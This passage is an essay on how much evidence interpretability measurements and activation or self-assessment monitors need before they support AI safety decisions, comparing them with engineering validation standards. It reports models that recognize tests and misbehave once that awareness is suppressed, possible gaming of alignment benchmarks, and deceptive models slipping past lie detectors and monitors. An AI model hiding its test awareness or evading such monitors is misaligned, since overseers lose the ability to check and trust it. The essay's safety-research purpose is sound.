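> Deleting the 1,000 listed documents and repeating the fine-tuning reduced dangerous answers from 10% to 3.6% (95% interval 2.4% to 4.8%). We do not claim that every listed document is harmful. We withdraw our claim that the circuit accounts for all the dangerous answers, because 70 of 200 remained when we overwrote the circuit. A monitor that reads the circuit flagged 75% of new dangerous answers (95% interval 69% to 80%) with 1% false alarms. It can supplement but not replace the existing filter. We cancelled our test of single connections outside the circuit. We have not tested other drugs, other languages,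 documents from the original training, or the circuit and monitor in the retrained model.

The last omission is the most urgent to fix because deleting the documents produces a different model, which may no longer use the same circuit. The 75% may therefore not apply to the model the company wants to release.

### How much evidence each use needs

How much evidence a measurement needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A monitor that catches 75% of dangerous answers would be very useful for finding examples to study, but it would be a poor reason to declare a chatbot safe.

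**Generating hypotheses** needs the least checking, because a bad hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suits this use. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and another is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are true or readable. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers then tested their findings with independent methods.

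**Ranking candidates for review** requires evidence that the ranking beats both a random order and a simpler method such as text search. Suppose reviewers have time to read 500 documents, and 1% of all documents are harmful. A random selection would contain about five harmful documents. A ranking that finds 50 is very useful even if its scores are ten times too large, provided nobody assumes the unread documents are harmless.

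**Monitoring a deployed model** requires a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, both measured on cases not used to build the monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports such rates for a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be manageable if a second system sorted the flags, but not if every flag blocked a user.

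The 78% is a rate of agreement with another classifier, so it cannot measure harm that both systems miss, though Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Anthropic uses the system as an additional layer, so its value depends on whether it catches cases the other layers miss. If the invented company's existing filter misses 10% of dangerous answers, adding a monitor that misses 25% reduces the combined miss rate to 2.5% when the two fail independently, but leaves it at 10% when the monitor misses everything the filter misses.

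Monitors that read activations are at a similar stage. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking complete explanations of networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems reasonable, because an extra monitor can be worth running even if nobody knows its miss rate precisely, but a company that relied on it alone would need to know the rate. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI systems, warns that the effectiveness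 and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

**Supporting a safety decision** needs the most evidence, because the claim is usually that something is absent. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who hopes these methods can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Sample size is part of the problem. If a model behaves safely in all of 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000. Even if the trials match real use perfectly, that bound allows 1,000 failures a day in a model used a million times a day.

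Companies therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, none stronger than "unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several kinds of evidence at once.

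### Usefulness or guarantees

Some researchers would judge all these measurements by how well they work on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a real safety problem. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Finding this did not require a complete explanation of the model.

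Nanda and colleagues also describe what they think they lost by using other measures. They spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which they judged largely by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They found it hard to say what a given reconstruction error meant, and learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not.

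A method can succeed on the task for the wrong reason. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, goes further and argues that pursuing better scores displaces the pursuit of understanding. This seems too pessimistic, since Nanda and colleagues also accept a falsifiable prediction about a model's workings as a proxy task, and such a prediction tests understanding directly.

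The opposing view is that a safety decision needs a formal guarantee, meaning a proof or bound that also covers untested cases. An average over test cases gives little information about a rare failure, and even less about a model that behaves well because it has recognized the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. A higher score on a practical task would not show whether this has happened.

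But hardly any guarantees of the required kind exist. The convergence theorems for SGLD make assumptions that deep networks violate, and the AtP* bound does not cover parts that back each other up. A proof that a sampler is accurate also wouldn't show that a model with a low LLC is safe. Cotra says there are no settled methods even for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so it isn't clear what a proof would have to establish.

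A measurement that has only been shown to be useful is good enough for generating hypotheses and ranking candidates, and for a monitor that backs up other defences, as long as the test cases resemble real ones. It isn't enough for a decision that would be disastrous if the measurement were wrong. The standard for such a decision stays the same when guarantees are unavailable, so the decision should rest mainly on safeguards that would work even if the measurement were wrong, such as limits on what the model can access.

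### How engineers validate simulations

Engineers who simulate bridges, reactors and medical implants faced a similar choice and settled on graded standards. They distinguish verification, which checks how accurately a program solves its equations, from validation, which checks how accurately those equations describe reality. R-hat is a form of verification because it checks only the sampler, while retraining a model without certain documents is closer to validation.

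According to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), verification and validation are well defined only for specified quantities of interest, and validation also requires stating how much accuracy the intended use needs. The report notes that a model can capture the large-scale features of a physical system but get the small-scale ones wrong, which may not matter if only the large-scale ones are of interest. This supports checking only the number that a study will report, provided the researcher has specified that number and its tolerance early on.

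Several of the National Research Council's recommendations for engineers apply directly here. The Council advises repeating a calculation at different levels of refinement, as an LLC researcher does by halving the step size. It also recommends predicting data not used in the validation, and recording every omitted factor with the reason for omitting it.

ASME (2026), a society of mechanical engineers, summarizes standards that put these ideas into practice. One describes how to measure a simulation's accuracy for a specified variable at a specified point. Another, for medical devices, bases the credibility required of a simulation on how heavily a decision relies on it and the consequences of a wrong decision. By that rule, the same influence scores could be good enough for choosing documents to review but not for justifying a release.

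The comparison is limited partly because engineers start with more knowledge. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, explain that traditional simulations derive their equations from physical principles such as conservation laws, whereas machine learning infers relationships from data, and these need not be causal. They are writing about learned models of physical systems, such as glaciers, where physics still limits the possible answers, but nothing comparable limits what a language model may have learned. The same lack of knowledge affects calibration on small models. ASME lists a standard for analysing how small nuclear test facilities differ from full-size systems, but researchers have no accepted theory for predicting which differences between a small network and a large one will change a sampler's error.

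Validation also needs an independent measurement to compare against. Researchers can check influence scores by retraining the model, at least for groups of documents. For a circuit, they can measure the effect of an intervention but cannot separately observe the mechanism it is meant to reveal. Nobody has an independent measurement of the true LLC of a large language model.

The National Research Council adds that validation gives direct information only about conditions that the observations cover. An engineer can often list the loads and temperatures that a bridge will meet, but a chatbot's users can type anything. Unlike a bridge, a chatbot may also behave differently when it detects a test.
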